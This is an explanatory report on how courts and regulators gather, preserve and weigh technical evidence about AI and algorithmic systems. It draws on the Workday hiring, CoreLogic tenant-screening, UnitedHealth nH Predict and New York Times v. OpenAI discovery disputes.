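# How courts and regulators gather and weigh technical evidence about AI systems

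## What counts as technical evidence about an AI system

Technical evidence about an AI system is the material a court or regulator uses to work out what the system did, why, and whether its maker described it truthfully. Derek Mobley, for example, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and says he got none of them. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He believes the software screened him out, but no employer told him so. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied partly on the hour of the emails when it found automation plausible in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). In November 2026, Workday argued that for most of the more than 15,000 people who have joined his age discrimination claim, "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored them at all, according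 to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

Similar disputes, involving many kinds of software, have arisen over sentencing, credit, housing, public benefits, DNA analysis and copyright. The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. This definition covers both chatbots and programs that rank résumés.

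The company that makes or sells an AI system (the vendor) usually holds most of the evidence about it. The organisation that uses the system on people (the deployer) holds some, and the person it is used on may have little more than a rejection email. Job seekers are suing Eightfold, a hiring vendor, over what they allege are secretive reports that help employers screen candidates. Eightfold disputes the claims (Kulp, 2026, *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool*).

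### The materials and what each can prove

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) studies litigation over automated systems and sorts the contested material into models, data, documentation and logs. It adds that a party also needs expertise, computing power and infrastructure to use this material. A slightly finer division is useful in practice because each kind of material helps answer a different question.

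| Material | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: the numbers a model learned in training, which together determine its outputs | How this version responds to any input an examiner cares to try | What an earlier version did, or what its makers intended |
| Training data: the examples the model learned from | That a certain book, or a certain group of people, was in the material or missing from it | That the model retained the item, or that it affected a given output |
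| Source code: the program's written instructions | Which information the program reads, which cases it discards, where it sets a cut-off | What a model learned when the program trained it |
| Configuration settings: the choices a deployer makes when installing the system | Whether a feature was on, and with what threshold | Whether the feature worked well, or whether staff followed it |
| Logs: stored records of inputs and outputs in use | What went in and what came out for one person on one day | Why that output came out, or anything about events that left no record |
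| Design documents | What the makers knew, intended and chose between | That the finished system matches the plan |
| Internal tests | How often the system erred on the cases its maker picked, and when the maker knew | How often it errs on other people or in other conditions |

Configuration settings may be the first evidence worth requesting, because they can show whether a feature was in use. Workday's Candidate Skills Match compares an application with a job posting and gives the employer a label such as "strong" or "low". The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes Workday's statement in discovery that employers can switch the feature on or off. If an employer had it off, that setting is enough to show, without examining the model, that the feature did not score that employer's applicants.

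Source code is most useful as evidence when people wrote the system's rules by hand. Cen and colleagues describe an audit of FST, a DNA-analysis program, in which examiners read the code and found that the program left out certain weakly informative locations on the DNA. Neither the published method nor the documentation had disclosed this, and later work showed that it led the program to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Many different programs can fit the same description of a method, so a program's code may contain a fault that the description does not reveal.

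Internal tests produce precise figures that should be read with caution. The most useful kind is a validation study, which measures a system's accuracy on cases whose right answer is known. But accuracy can fall when the system is used on different people or in different conditions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court recognised this in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which challenged the use of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court let judges keep using the scores but required reports containing them to warn that no study had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

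### Why a model differs from an ordinary document

Vendors update their AI models and retire old ones, and Cen and colleagues point out that this can prevent anyone from examining the version responsible for the disputed behaviour. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the deployer may never have had a copy. Even the model's weights may not be enough to recreate the system, because the surrounding code, the settings and any standing instructions to the model also shape its output.

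Some models also give different outputs for identical input. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so a single test proves little. If a chatbot produces a certain defamatory sentence in 2% of its replies to a question, an examiner who asks the question 50 times still has a 36% chance of never seeing it (0.98⁵⁰). Many scoring tools, however, return the same number for the same application every time, so an examiner should find out early which kind of system is at issue.

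The third difference is that a conventional program's code contains its rules, as FST's did, while a machine learning model's behavior also depends on weights set during training. Engineers write code that sets the general form of the model and the training procedure, which then adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. The same code, run on two employers' past hiring decisions, yields two different models, one of which may mark down older applicants while the other does not. Reading the weights does not help much by itself, since they are a very long list of unlabeled numbers. A party that wins access only to the source code may therefore lack the evidence it needs to show how the model treats applicants.

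### The stages from preservation to finding

Technical evidence must first be preserved before anyone can base a finding on it. Under US federal procedure, parties should keep relevant electronic material once they anticipate a lawsuit, but software often deletes records long before then. Canadian immigration officers used a tool called Chinook to view visa applications in spreadsheets that were deleted after a day. When an applicant challenged a refusal in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the spreadsheets no longer existed.

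The next stage is discovery, when each side can make the other hand over relevant material before trial. In US federal courts, the requesting party is entitled to material that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case. The producing party can therefore resist by disputing the material's value or by pointing to the cost of producing it. Regulators instead use their statutory powers to demand information, often before any lawsuit exists. Many AI cases never get past discovery. Cen and colleagues found that fights over access arise mainly before trial, and that the court's response often determines whether a case stalls or settles.

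Evidence is admissible if a court may consider it. Federal courts in the United States have decided admissibility under the Federal Rules of Evidence since 1975, according to U.S. Courts' *Objection! How the Federal Rules of Evidence Promote Fair Trials* (2026). Evidence must first be relevant, which is easy to establish. Under *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence*, an item is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Most technical evidence reaches a judge or jury as expert opinion, which must pass a harder test.

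Weight is how much a piece of evidence counts once it has been admitted. A jury may give little weight to a vendor's own accuracy study, even if it is admissible, because the vendor chose the test cases. US agencies can generally admit any relevant evidence that isn't repetitive, so parties before a regulator argue mostly about weight. The finding is the conclusion that the judge, jury or agency draws from all the evidence it has weighed.

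### The tests for expert opinion

The federal test for expert testimony is Rule 702, also called the *Daubert* standard after a 1993 Supreme Court decision. Under the amended rule, the party offering the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help the court or jury, that the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case (Trial Magazine, 2025).

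The amendment took effect on 1 December 2023 after six years of work, according to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* by Capra (2024), the reporter of the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman 2026) that the rule was changed because many courts had been treating its requirements as questions of weight. Suppose a case concerns a decision made with an AI model three years ago, but the expert tested this year's version. A judge who treats the mismatch as a question of weight lets the jury hear the opinion and decide how much to discount it. Under the amended rule, the judge must first decide whether tests of the new version are a sufficient basis for an opinion about the old one, and must exclude the opinion if the party offering it cannot show that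 they are.

Some states, including California and New York, use the older *Frye* standard, named after a 1923 decision about an early lie detector. Under this standard, judges decide whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. This works well for a technique that many laboratories use in the same way, but less well for commercial software, because scientists can accept a method without knowing that one company's version of it contains an error.

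### How much proof is enough

The standard of proof depends on the kind of case. A civil claimant in the United States normally has to show that the disputed fact is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. English, Canadian and Australian courts call it the balance of probabilities. Some civil claims, such as fraud in many states, require clear and convincing evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

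A US agency that holds a formal hearing generally decides by a preponderance of the evidence, as the Supreme Court held in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). A court that later reviews the agency's factual findings usually asks only whether substantial evidence supports them, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind could accept as adequate. An agency's finding about an algorithm can therefore stand even if the judges would have decided differently.

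The standard for admitting evidence is easily confused with the standard for the verdict. The party offering an item must prove the facts that make it admissible by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not. Furman reports that his committee wants to write this requirement into the text of the rules. The same standard for admission applies in criminal trials, so a judge may admit a DNA program's result after finding that the method is more likely than not reliable, even though the jury must still find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt to convict.

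Claimants also need stronger evidence as a case goes on. To get past a motion to dismiss, a claimant needs allegations that show "more than a sheer possibility" of unlawful conduct, and Mobley's night-time emails helped to meet that test. They will not be enough at the next stage. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed notice to other applicants after a lenient first review and said that a stricter one would follow discovery; the hearing is due on 9 March 2027. Workday counted 112 employers in the applicants' declarations that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. If applications were spread evenly among them, fewer than one in five went to an employer with such a feature on, which falls well short of "more likely than not" for any one applicant. The particular employer's settings would be much stronger evidence than this average.

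### Evidence about a system and evidence produced by one

In Mobley's case, the software itself is in dispute. Courts also receive the output of AI systems as evidence of something else, as when a prosecutor offers a facial recognition match to show who was in a shop.

The same record can be used to prove what an AI system did or to prove that its output was correct. Suppose a log shows that a hiring tool marked an applicant "low". If she offers the log to prove that the tool scored her, it only has to be an accurate record of what happened, whether or not she deserved the mark. But if the employer offers the mark to prove that she lacked the skills for the job, its value as evidence depends on the tool's reliability, and the court has to ask how the tool arrives at its marks and how often they are wrong.

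Furman argues that a program's output is hard to assess because the source of any unreliability may be hidden in the program, and because nobody can cross-examine a program as they would a witness. If an expert relies on the output, Rule 702 applies to the expert's opinion. The rule does not clearly apply when the witness only ran the program and does not know how it works. A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap, but the committee held it back for further study in May 2026.

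Proving that a printout came from an AI system does not show that its contents are reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) called the problem with machine learning "one of reliability, not authenticity". Deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images, do raise an authenticity problem, but courts have seen few so far. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen respondents reported having dealt with the issue.

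The committee's current draft would have a court judge reliability by considering whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps and whether its output can be reproduced. Answering those questions depends on training data, internal tests and logs. A defendant contesting a face match may therefore need much the same material from the vendor as an applicant suing over a hiring tool, even though the software is not the subject of the defendant's case.

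## Turning a legal claim into a question that can be tested

Testing whether a tenant-screening program "discriminates" requires knowing which version ran, on what settings, on which people and when. CrimSAFE, made by CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, searches criminal records from more than 800 US jurisdictions after a landlord enters an applicant's details. The landlord chooses which types of offence count, how serious they must be and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. Because of these settings, two landlords using identical software can turn away very different people.

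Each element of a legal claim needs its own question. Arroyo, a Connecticut tenant, brought a disparate impact claim over CrimSAFE. Such a claim alleges that a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit set out three steps for disparate impact claims in housing. The claimant first shows that a practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. The defendant can then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose. The claimant can reply that another practice would serve that purpose with less discriminatory effect.

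For one landlord in one year, the first step becomes two factual questions: did the landlord's settings flag a larger share of Hispanic applicants than of others, and did those flags lead to refusals? The second step might depend on whether tenants with such records caused more damage than other tenants. For the third, an examiner could rerun the same applications with a shorter lookback period and count the applicants who are still flagged.

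Writing out the question also shows whether the evidence needed to answer it exists. A flagging rate is the number of people flagged divided by the number who applied. Cen and colleagues report that CoreLogic recorded race only for applicants whose names matched a criminal record, so its files did not show how many people of each race had applied. Ordering the company to produce documents could not have filled that gap. A claimant who spots such a gap early has time to look elsewhere, for instance in the landlord's application files.

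### Four claims and the least evidence for each

The last column of this table gives the least evidence that could answer the question, which is usually far less than the vendor holds. Cen and colleagues propose that courts use a similar minimum as the baseline when deciding how much access to order. The hiring and copyright rows adapt their examples.

| Claim | Technical question | Least evidence that could answer it |
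|---|---|---|
| Hiring: a screening tool disadvantages applicants over 40 | Did the version this employer used in 2025, on its settings, reject a larger share of its applicants over 40 than of its younger ones? | The settings, and each applicant's age and result. If nobody kept the results, a chance to run that version on a sample of the applications |
| Credit: a lender gave a false reason for refusing a loan | In the version that scored this applicant, did the factor the lender named lower her score more than the factors it left out? | Her logged inputs and score, and a chance to rerun that version with each factor changed in turn |
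| Sentencing: a judge relied on an inaccurate risk score | How often did Wisconsin defendants with this score, from this version, go on to reoffend? | A study that followed Wisconsin defendants whom that version had scored |
| Copyright: a developer trained its model on a publisher's articles | Can the model reproduce the articles when similar models released before their publication cannot? | The articles, and a chance to query both the older and the newer models |

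A developer may say that its model was only predicting stock journalistic phrases, and the copyright question is designed to rule out that explanation. A model released before an article appeared cannot have learned from it, so if that model also produces the passage, the developer's explanation is plausible. If only later models can produce it, copying is more likely. If the developer has retired the older models, a search of the training data may be needed instead.

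The sentencing row comes from *State v. Loomis*. The court had no Wisconsin study of COMPAS, so it accepted one from New York as evidence that the tool was reasonably accurate. Even a Wisconsin study could only have shown how often defendants with Loomis's score reoffended, not whether he would.

### The defence that the tool only assisted

Before anyone examines a tool, its maker or user often argues that it only assisted the person who made the decision. A court that accepts this may conclude that how the tool works is irrelevant. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, the Federal Court accepted the government's description of Chinook as a way to display information to visa officers. The court then found the officers' working notes "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all", as Cen and colleagues recount.

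But the defence is a factual claim, and it can be tested with evidence such as what the person could see, how often they overruled the tool, and whether they were penalised for doing so. A Houston school district, for example, said that a teacher's computed score was only one input into dismissal decisions. The court doubted this because the district's board had set a goal of removing 85% of teachers with ineffective ratings and judged principals partly on whether they met such targets.

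In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, could live with her. CoreLogic's tenant-screening tool, CrimSAFE, returned "Record(s) Found", and the property manager, WinnResidential, refused him. The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which prosecutors later withdrew. According to the 2023 trial judgment of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*, the leasing staff did not tell Arroyo the reason. They could not see the record because WinnResidential had chosen a setting that hid it from on-site staff.

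The trial court ruled that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic because the landlord decided whom to accept. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed in February 2026, holding that the act excludes no class of defendant and that a company other than the landlord can be liable. CoreLogic still won, because Arroyo had not proved that its conduct was the proximate, or direct, cause of the refusal. WinnResidential had chosen the relevant offences and the lookback period, and it made the final decision. CrimSAFE shows every user the full record by default, but WinnResidential had restricted access because it worried that staff who earned leasing commissions would let the commissions influence their decisions.

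The hidden record therefore gave each side an argument. It left the person at the desk with nothing to judge, which Cen and colleagues find hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the landlord kept its discretion. But the landlord had chosen to hide the record, which weakened the case against CoreLogic. Source code would probably not have changed the result. Evidence about how WinnResidential's managers used the reports might have helped Arroyo more. The company had said in an earlier proceeding that it did not know the facts behind the criminal findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. If the managers had never opened a report or reversed a flag, Arroyo could have argued more strongly that the landlord was just passing on CoreLogic's output. She would still have had to show why the landlord's choice of criteria did not defeat that argument.

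Two Black homeowners, Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, say that State Farm's claims software subjects Black customers to more delay and paperwork. They rely on a 2021 survey of about 800 policyholders, in which Black claimants were 39% more likely to have to submit extra documents. State Farm replies that employees handle each claim individually, whatever the software does with it first. This argument could also prevent the homeowners from suing on behalf of a class, because class members must share a common question. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), separate decisions by individual employees do not provide one.

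In *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, nobody in the courtroom seemed sure at first which tools existed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, the magistrate judge addressed this in February 2024 by splitting discovery into phases. The parties would first identify the tools that separate potentially fraudulent or complex claims from straightforward ones. Data on claims across the class would come later.

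According to Cen and colleagues, the first phase of discovery produced about 14,700 pages and confirmed that nearly two dozen tools were in use, but it produced no claims-level data. State Farm's lawyers objected that basic questions about what the tools were for and whether they used predictive modelling went beyond this phase, and company witnesses did not answer them. The homeowners never learned whether anyone had tested the tools for racial bias. They also did not get most of the training materials, which could have shown whether staff were free to depart from a tool's output. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois largely denied their motion for more discovery in January 2025 (*Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, 2025).

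State Farm then asked to argue class certification on this record. The court refused in June 2025 and ordered the second phase, and discovery was still under way in February 2026. Identifying the tools first was reasonable, because the homeowners could hardly ask precise questions about software they couldn't name. But a list of tools cannot show whether software or staff caused the delays. To test that, the homeowners need each tool's input and output for each claim, along with the claimant's race and how long the claim took. If similar claims take longer when a tool marks them as suspicious, regardless of who handles them, individual discretion becomes a poor explanation for the delays.

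The claimants in *Lokken* based their lawsuit against UnitedHealth on who makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealth promised in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make them. The claimants allege that nH Predict, a program that projects how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, took over this work. They say that the company set targets to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the projected days, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. UnitedHealth says that the program is only a guide.

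UnitedHealth asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota to limit the first stage of discovery to whether it had used nH Predict "in place of" physicians in the named patients' cases. The court refused in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2025). Cen and colleagues point out that the proposal would have made a physician's formal approval the decisive fact and excluded evidence of how often physicians overrode the program across the class.

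A second order, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce its AI Review Board's documents about the program, and records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of staff who recommend care. But it can withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the program, which the court did not consider relevant to a contract claim.

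The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, took the order as a sign that courts may compel companies to disclose the inner workings of such tools. That is only half right, given what the court refused, but the refusal fits the claim. Source code might explain why the program projected 14 days of care, but it would not show whether a physician felt free to approve 20. Claimants trying to prove that the projections themselves were unsound would have a much better argument for obtaining the data and rules.

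The complaint also alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, which is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Cen and colleagues cite the complaint's estimate that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. A reversal also shows only that the reviewer disagreed with the denial, not that the program misjudged the number of days.

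When sued, officials in Michigan tried the opposite defence, arguing that a program, rather than any person, was responsible. The state's unemployment agency had let the program, MiDAS, decide fraud cases with no human involvement between October 2013 and August 2015. A federal appeals court rejected the defence in 2019 because the officials had put MiDAS in place and knowingly enforced its invalid decisions. Proof that people simply followed a program can therefore strengthen a case against the organisation that used it, even if the claim against the vendor fails, as it did in Arroyo's case.

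### Questions that are too broad, too narrow or about the wrong version

Courts are more likely to refuse a broad request. The *Lokken* claimants asked for everything UnitedHealth had given any government body about its assessment of medical claims. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota found this overbroad for such a heavily regulated company, and limited the request to investigations of nH Predict or other AI tools used in decisions about post-acute care, the kind of care at issue. It also excluded two types of hospital after UnitedHealth submitted a declaration that the program was not used there and the claimants offered no contrary evidence.

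A study that covers too many employers can also hide a real effect. Suppose a feature lowers older applicants' pass rate by 10 percentage points, but only one employer in ten has switched it on. If the employers receive similar numbers of applicants, a study that pools them all will show a drop of one point, which the vendor can plausibly attribute to chance or to differences between applicants.

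Narrow wording causes trouble too, especially when it depends on a technical label. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Discovery Analysis Litigating Platform Design Discussion Draft* (2025) identifies inconsistent definitions of terms such as "algorithmic tool" as a fundamental problem in lawsuits over online platforms. State Farm wanted to limit the first phase of discovery to "machine learning algorithms and artificial intelligence tools", which could have excluded simpler programs that sort claims by fixed rules. Workday told claimants it had no evaluation data for its skills-matching feature because the feature was "an algorithm, not a model". A request that describes what the software does, such as ranking applicants or routing claims, is harder to avoid in this way.

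Testing a claim about an AI tool may require evidence from before the tool was in use. UnitedHealth started using nH Predict in July 2019 and objected to producing documents from before then. The court ordered it to produce its policies and procedures from January 2017 onwards, because the claimants needed to see what had changed. A before-and-after comparison is still only circumstantial evidence, since other practices may have changed at the same time.

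Testing the wrong version of a program can undermine even careful work. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case, prosecutors relied on validation studies of TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program. As Cen and colleagues note, every study the prosecutors cited predated the version used in the case, so the studies could not show whether later changes had introduced an error. The defence asked for that version's source code, change logs and bug reports. Change logs are worth requesting early in any such dispute because they can show which older tests still apply and which an examiner needs to repeat.

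## Preserving and inspecting training data, logs, code and weights

An examiner can test the version of a system that made a disputed decision only if someone has kept it. The usual safeguard is a litigation hold, in which a company suspends routine deletion once it expects a lawsuit. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan warn in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that traditional holds miss short-lived data that a system generates automatically. A company that tells its staff to keep every email can still lose important evidence if its AI product overwrites that data.

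### What to freeze and how to identify it

A hold for an AI system should list each part of the system. It should start with the model's weights and the code that runs them, because a vendor can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Next, it should list the settings, including the thresholds the deployer chose and, for a language model, how much randomness the software uses when it picks words. It should also list a language model's system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally don't see. If the system looks things up before it answers, the parties will want a copy of everything it could look up.

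Filters are easy to forget when inspecting an AI system. OpenAI added one to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Anyone who tests ChatGPT with that filter running learns little about how often it reproduced articles before OpenAI added the filter.

The hold must also cover the logs and a dated snapshot of the training data. Preserving every log from a popular product is expensive and retains private conversations that users expected to be deleted. Maatman and colleagues therefore advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for one group of users, one region or one product at a time.

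Both sides need a way to check that a frozen file has not changed. The usual method is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. Changing one number in the weights produces a different string. If the vendor hands over the hash on the day of the freeze, an expert can recompute it two years later and confirm that nobody has altered the file. But a matching hash cannot show that this was the model that rejected an applicant in March. To establish that, the parties need dated records of which version was running when, or logs that name the version in every entry.

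### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build ChatGPT. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that other publishers have since joined, including the Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and Ziff Davis. ChatGPT's logs matter to them because a logged answer that repeats an article is direct evidence of copying. According to a motion by the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026), the Times wrote to OpenAI in January 2024 about the company's duty to keep records of users' requests and the models' output. OpenAI kept deleting some conversations, and a year later the publishers asked the court for an order.

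In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages discovery in the case, refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked why OpenAI could not separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it had still not told the court whether it would set those chats aside without an order, and it appeared from the publishers' figures to be deleting a significant number. Wang then directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ..." from 13 May onwards (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The order applied even where a user or a privacy law required deletion.

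OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), the 16 May order refusing that request, records the company's argument that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the small number it destroyed could not add much, and that the publishers had not even begun to analyse the existing ones. This argument depends on the deleted chats resembling the rest, and they may not. Someone who used ChatGPT to get at paywalled articles might have had a particular reason to delete the conversation, and nobody can check once it is gone. Maatman and colleagues write that Wang thought it too early to decide questions of proportionality and sampling bias, and kept the preservation order in force in the meantime.

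OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted logs lasted about four and a half months. On 9 October 2025 the court approved an agreement that ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs for certain accounts, which the parties identified by their domains. The original order covered only later deletions, so it could not restore anything OpenAI had deleted in the sixteen months after the Times sued.

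A company can also make a log useless without deleting it. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI stores conversations in searchable tables for 30 days and then deletes or compresses them. They say OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer logs on at least 24 occasions after the lawsuit began, and that nobody can search the compressed files. A hold that only forbids deletion would permit this. The publishers had proposed a less burdensome arrangement in which OpenAI would search each month's logs for their articles before compressing or deleting them. OpenAI replied that it had no technical means to do this. The publishers now say that this was false and that OpenAI kept deleting logs even after the May order, and they have asked for sanctions.

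### Rules for the inspection room

The parties must also settle who may inspect the evidence, where, and with what tools. In September 2024, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright lawsuit by authors in California, led to one of the first protocols specifically for training data. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, most of these protocols copy the rules that software companies have long used when an opponent reviews their source code. Only people cleared to see the most confidential material under the protective order may take part, and some protocols also make them sign a non-disclosure agreement. They work at a standalone computer in a secure room, where they may take notes and request printouts but may not copy the data directly. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that the court in the Times case allowed review of ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with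 no internet connection.

These rules suit source code better than training data, mainly because of size. Sterne Kessler compares the roughly 100 million lines of code in Facebook's app with the 15 trillion tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) used to train Meta's language model Llama 3. An experienced programmer can find a suspicious function by reading code, but nobody can read 15 trillion tokens, so people inspecting training data find only what their search tools can find. The *Tremblay* claimants had to cancel a search for one of their works because it was going to take more than six hours.

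Newer protocols therefore cover the search tools as well as the inspection room. The *Tremblay* protocol provides for a README file that explains how the data is organised and how to search it. Many protocols also require the developer to supply suitable software. When record companies sued the music generator Udio, they were able to search its training data with Audible Magic, a program that recognises recordings by their sound. A text search would have been little use because a file's name may not identify the song in it.

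A protocol should also come after a list of what exists. The publishers say they first saw the name "Giraffe" in June 2024, among the search terms in an email attachment. Giraffe was an OpenAI project on regurgitation, the reproduction of training text in a model's answers. They say an OpenAI witness confirmed only in April 2026, after fact discovery had closed, that the company could search its logs and had already compiled more than 80 million anonymised conversations. That testimony came in a second round of questioning, which the court had ordered after finding the witness poorly prepared for the first. Sworn answers in 2024 about which datasets and internal search tools OpenAI had might have spared both sides much of what followed.

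### Searching OpenAI's training data

At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI said that it did not "currently have tools to search" its training data efficiently. It offered to let the publishers search the data themselves in a "sandbox", a tightly controlled environment in a single room in San Francisco, and set up two virtual machines (simulated computers that run on larger ones) for them. The publishers' lawyers and experts flew in to use the machines. They complained that there were nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, that OpenAI refused to install some software, and that it shut down searches before they had finished.

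On 20 November 2024 the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI blamed improper handling of the sandbox, according to Cen and colleagues. The publishers, who had put in more than 150 hours by then, said what remained was too unreliable to show where OpenAI had used their articles. Recording who logged in to the machine and copying the results each night would have taken little effort. The login record might have settled who erased the data, and the copies would have limited the loss.

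The publishers then tried to make OpenAI do the work through requests for admission, which are written statements that the other side must admit or deny. OpenAI objected that it would have to deal with nearly 500 million of them. It eventually agreed to help search the data if the publishers narrowed their requests, and the parties settled on matching by web address and by six-word sequences. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI produced its searches nine months after telling the court it could not run them.

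In the first method, the publishers supply base addresses such as www.nytimes.com, and OpenAI searches its data for them. In the second, the publishers supply sets of six-word sequences from each article. The table compares these methods with two other shortcuts that parties have used or suggested.

| Search method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Pages that came from the publisher's own site | Copies on other websites, and text that has lost its address |
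| Six-word sequences | Word-for-word passages, whatever site they came from | Paraphrases, and quotations of fewer than six words |
| A hash of each work | Exact copies of a whole file | A copy that differs by one character |
| A minimum length | Complete books | Extracts, separate chapters and short works |

Word matching can also flag text that wasn't copied. The sequence "the White House said in a" must appear in thousands of unrelated articles, so a single match doesn't prove copying, and the parties have to agree on how many are enough. An 800-word article contains 795 overlapping six-word sequences. If 700 of them appear in one document, that document is almost certainly a copy, but if only three do, both texts may be quoting the same press release.

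The minimum length comes from *Tremblay*, where OpenAI offered the authors suing it only those documents in a GPT-4 training dataset called English Colang that ran to 20,000 words or more. OpenAI argued that producing the whole dataset would be burdensome and would leave it on a less secure system. The authors answered that the cut-off would hide some of the infringement. That seems right, since it would exclude a novel that a website posts one chapter at a time. On 27 January 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset to the authors' lawyers. It also told the parties to file an updated security protocol, and let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical specifications out of the public record. Debevoise's account suggests that security concerns affected the terms of access more than how much data OpenAI had to produce.

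In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case by authors against the maker of Llama, the court instead limited discovery to the refined datasets, because the raw material was "massive compared to the datasets actually used" and out of proportion to the needs of the case. According to Sterne Kessler, Meta's records of how it had gathered and filtered the data also made some of the raw data unnecessary. This limit is sensible if the question is what the model learned from. But if a company downloads a book and filters it out before training, the refined data will contain no trace of that copy. A claimant who says the download itself was unlawful therefore needs the raw data or a record of the downloads.

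The *Kadrey* court was more generous about fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an already trained model using a smaller, carefully chosen dataset. The authors suing Meta had offered evidence that it created its fine-tuning data from datasets containing copyrighted works, so the data might have included parts of their books. The court held that they were "entitled to learn if that in fact happened". They did not have to prove it first, which matters because only Meta could have supplied the proof.

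### From 20 million conversations to 108 million

The dispute over ChatGPT's existing logs was mainly about who would search them. In July 2025 the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million and said it would first de-identify them by removing names and other details that could reveal who the users were. The publishers accepted but kept the right to ask for more. In October OpenAI instead offered to run search terms over the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

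Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November to produce all 20 million ChatGPT conversations. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI asked the court to reconsider, arguing that courts do not let people who sue Google dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. The comparison is fair on privacy, as people tell chatbots things they would hesitate to put in an email. It is weaker on relevance, because ChatGPT writes the answers that the publishers say infringe their copyright, whereas Google doesn't write its users' emails.

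District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, and Data Privacy and Security Insider sets out his reasons. The sample was a tiny share of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps, OpenAI had de-identified it, and a protective order governed its use. Users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike the people secretly wiretapped in the case OpenAI relied on. Conversations containing no news articles were also relevant, because they could support OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. OpenAI had found no authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

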